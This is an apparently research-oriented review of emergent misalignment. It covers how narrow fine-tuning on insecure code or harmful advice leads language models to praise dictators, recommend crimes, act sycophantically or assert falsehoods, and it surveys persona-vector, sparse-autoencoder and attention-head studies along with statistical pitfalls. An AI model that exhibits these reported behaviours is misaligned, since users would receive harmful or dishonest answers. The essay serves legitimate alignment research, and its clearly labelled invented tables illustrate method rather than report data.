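In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad output starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes the original case, in which models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as security course material.

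*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the correlation design. It computes a persona vector as the difference between a model's activations when prompted to show a trait and its activations when prompted to suppress it, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). The researchers then fine-tuned models and found that the shift along a vector correlated with how much the model expressed the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation strong. But Nadaf notes that negative traits moved together in these experiments. A shift along a dishonesty vector might therefore predict dishonesty only because it accompanies a general increase in negative traits.

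Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after training on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most on 44 test prompts, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

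The rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models, which makes this result less surprising. The separation also doesn't show that the size of the rise matches the amount of misbehaviour. In one experiment, when 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature could therefore be a useful early warning, but a model can also shift internally without any measured change in behaviour.

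The toxic persona feature also did not control every kind of misbehaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different fine-tunes depend on the same direction. Nadaf reports that the directions from models trained on different narrow datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. A shared honesty mechanism should produce the same kind of transfer. But all the models started from the same checkpoint, so the result shows that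 different datasets can change one model similarly, and doesn't establish that models with different starting checkpoints share a mechanism.

### Similar data and similar directions

Several 2026 studies support the idea of common components. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature comparison in four open-weight models and found that bad training data strengthened several features, including those for deception and manipulation. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

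Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads shared across misaligned models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations toward misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001.

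They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, but the 95% interval for the difference from random heads excluded zero in all three cases.

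However, all three datasets consist of advice, which may explain much of the agreement. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on advice with models trained on insecure code. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the medical model's misalignment to 15.28%.

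Honesty data could create the same false impression of a shared mechanism. If several training sets consist of a user's wrong claim followed by a polite correction, the resulting directions might be similar because the conversations look alike. A stronger test would compare models trained on corrections, confessions and reports of failed tasks.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, either with LoRA adapters of different ranks or by updating all the weights. The cosine here is between the average change in the model's activations and a misalignment direction.

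| Training method | Cosine with misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| All weights | −0.10 | 0.1% |

Misalignment falls steadily as the cosine falls, and differences in the training data can't explain this trend. But each row comes from a single run, and Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosines on the same answers they used to find the direction. On other answers, all of these models moved away from the misalignment direction, although their order stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that LoRA moved the model toward misalignment.

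One of their five repeats of the rank-32 run also doesn't fit the pattern. Its activations moved 6.6 units along the direction, compared with 2.0 for a control trained on secure code, yet both models gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time. When they trained the model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the direction, misalignment rose from about 19% to about 28%. So a shift can track behaviour across several models without being a dependable way to control it.

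Nadaf got a cleaner result by removing four directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing four random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked the learning itself, not just its spread. The same experiment with honesty training would need to show that the model still became honest on the training tasks.

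Training may also change more than a model's position along a persona direction. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked models to give ratings from 0 to 5 while playing different characters. The share of GPT-4o's ratings that were either 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised it to 48%, so more than half of the increase might be due to fine-tuning on code of any kind.

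### Six invented held-out tests

Suppose researchers train a model to resist users' wrong opinions about science and then run six held-out tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Held-out test | Internal shift | Gain in honesty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting wrong opinions about history | 9 | 24 |
| Admitting an earlier falsehood | 5 | 7 |
| Reporting a failed task | 4 | 5 |
| Not inventing statistics | 3 | 8 |
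| Admitting ignorance | 2 | 4 |
| Not claiming to be human | 1 | 6 |

The average shift is 4 and the average gain is 9, so

r = 93 / √(40 × 280) = 0.88.

This looks like good evidence that one change explains the gains. But the history test differs from the training data only in its subject, and it contributes (9 − 4)(24 − 9) = 75 of the 93 in the numerator. Without it, the averages are 3 and 6, and

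r = 3 / √(10 × 10) = 0.30.

The Spearman correlation is less sensitive to one extreme point, but it also falls, from 0.60 to 0.30.

Without the history test, the other five tests provide very little evidence for or against a relationship. Their correlation is 0.30, and the usual 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.93. The six-test interval, from 0.23 to 0.99, excluded zero only because of the history test.

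Similarity to the training data is a possible confounder because it can increase both the internal shift and the gain on held-out tests. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 prompts were to the training data. The trained model's replies tended to be more harmful for closer prompts. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the best layer for each combination, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

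Separate habits, which help most on tests that resemble the training data, would produce the same pattern. To distinguish them from a shared mechanism, researchers can record each test's similarity z to the training data before training, and then calculate the partial correlation

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

If shift and gain correlate at 0.88, and each correlates with similarity at 0.90, their partial correlation controlling for similarity is (0.88 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.37. Estimating it accurately would take many more than six tests.

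A measure can also predict differences between questions but not between wordings of the same question. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them, which changed how harmful the replies were. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. Studies of honesty training could usefully check whether the internal shift predicts which wordings of a question the model answers honestly.

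### Checkpoints of a single run

Checkpoints are a cheap way to get more data points, but they give inflated correlations. Here is another invented example:

| Checkpoint | Total shift | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 16 |

Across checkpoints, the correlation between the total shift and the total gain in honesty is 0.97. But from one checkpoint to the next, the shift grew by 2, 1, 2 and 1, while honesty rose by 2, 4, 2 and 4 points. Honesty rose more when the shift grew less, so the correlation between the changes is −1.

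Total internal change and total gain on held-out tests correlate because both increase during training. Anything else that increases steadily, such as the length of the model's replies, would also correlate with the gain. Because each checkpoint starts from the previous one, fifty checkpoints provide far less information than fifty separate runs.

Nadaf calculated how much the first training step on insecure code would push the model toward a misaligned answer on each of 75 groups of prompts, then compared this forecast with the actual movement at six checkpoints. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.80. However, the relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375, so the later checkpoints added little. The forecasts for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material also correlated at 0.99. The forecast therefore mostly identified prompts on which the model's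 preferences are easy to move.

Separate training runs avoid most of these problems. A good template is *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), in which Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours (including sycophancy), 15 system prompts and two starting models. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the activations from the model's default state. After training, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under other prompts. Larger shifts in activations correlated with narrower generalisation, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They calculated the correlations separately for each behaviour, so differences between behaviours can't explain them.

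They then changed the distance directly by training the model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they later trained sycophancy under the playful prompt, it was 5.6 points more common there than under other prompts, compared with 26.0 points without the earlier training. But a control that left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.0211, also cut this gap to 16.9 points. So about 9 points of the 20-point reduction might come from the extra training rather than the shorter distance.

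### From harm to honesty

No published study appears to have correlated gains from honesty training with internal changes, either across held-out tests or across separate runs. *Spilling the Beans* suggests a good first comparison, between the weights and activations of its honesty-trained models and those of variants whose honesty transferred less well.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest to testing whether internal change tracks gains on held-out tests, though their training makes models less honest. They took 12 facts from recent news and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B to assert a false version of each. They used a linear truth probe to measure how strongly each copy still ranked the true version above the false one. The more strongly a copy favored the true version, the more misaligned its answers to unrelated questions tended to be, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77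 on two sets of questions. The 0.96 figure seems to exclude one outlier, a fact about Pluto.

Each point in this comparison is a separately trained model, so the correlation doesn't have the checkpoint problem. It suggests that teaching a model to contradict what it represents as true has wider effects than teaching it a falsehood it comes to accept. A second experiment supports this. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on replies written as if the model lived in a world where the false version was true produced less misalignment than training on replies written under an instruction to assert the false version.

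Persona vectors didn't predict that difference. When the researchers ran both kinds of training data through the original model, the two had similar projections on all eight vectors they tried, including one for dishonesty. A study of honesty training that measured only movement along a persona vector could likewise miss a change in coupling.

The findings about harm may carry over to honesty training, because good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on safety data about harassment and illegal acts improved behaviour in other safety categories, which the researchers had removed from the data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports similar generalisation from rewarding beneficial traits. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure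 code were enough to cut their insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%. If harmful training strengthens a persona that the model uses on many tasks, honesty training might strengthen a more candid one.

Some honesty-related behaviours also seem to share components. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) pruned parts of a model to make it less sycophantic. The improvement extended to a held-out dataset, new phrasings and different ways of influencing the model, while the model's general abilities changed little. This is fairly good evidence that responses to several forms of user pressure share a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that sycophancy shares one with, say, inventing statistics.

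Other evidence suggests that even sycophancy has several parts. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering changed how readily Qwen3-30B gave in to users but not how readily it praised them. Similar gains can also come with different internal changes, as in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues. Pooling models trained by different methods could therefore hide a relationship between internal change and gains that exists within each method.

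The direction may also measure something unintended. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks a sycophancy direction across the stages of a model's training. In SmolLM3-3B, steering either way along this direction made sycophantic answers less likely and strongly changed the model's preference between the letters A and B. A rise in the direction's score between stages might therefore reflect the answer format rather than sycophancy.

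The most important difference is probably that a harmful persona can push every reply the same way, whereas honesty requires different answers depending on what the model represents as true. In the earlier toy model, s = c·t + b·u, raising c from 1 to 2 adds 1 to s for a true statement and subtracts 1 for a false one. Over equal numbers of true and false statements, the average shift is zero however much c increases, so a correlation based on average shifts would miss the change. Researchers could instead measure how much training widens the gap in s between true and false statements under the same pressure (from 2 to 4 in this example) and test whether that widening predicts the gains.
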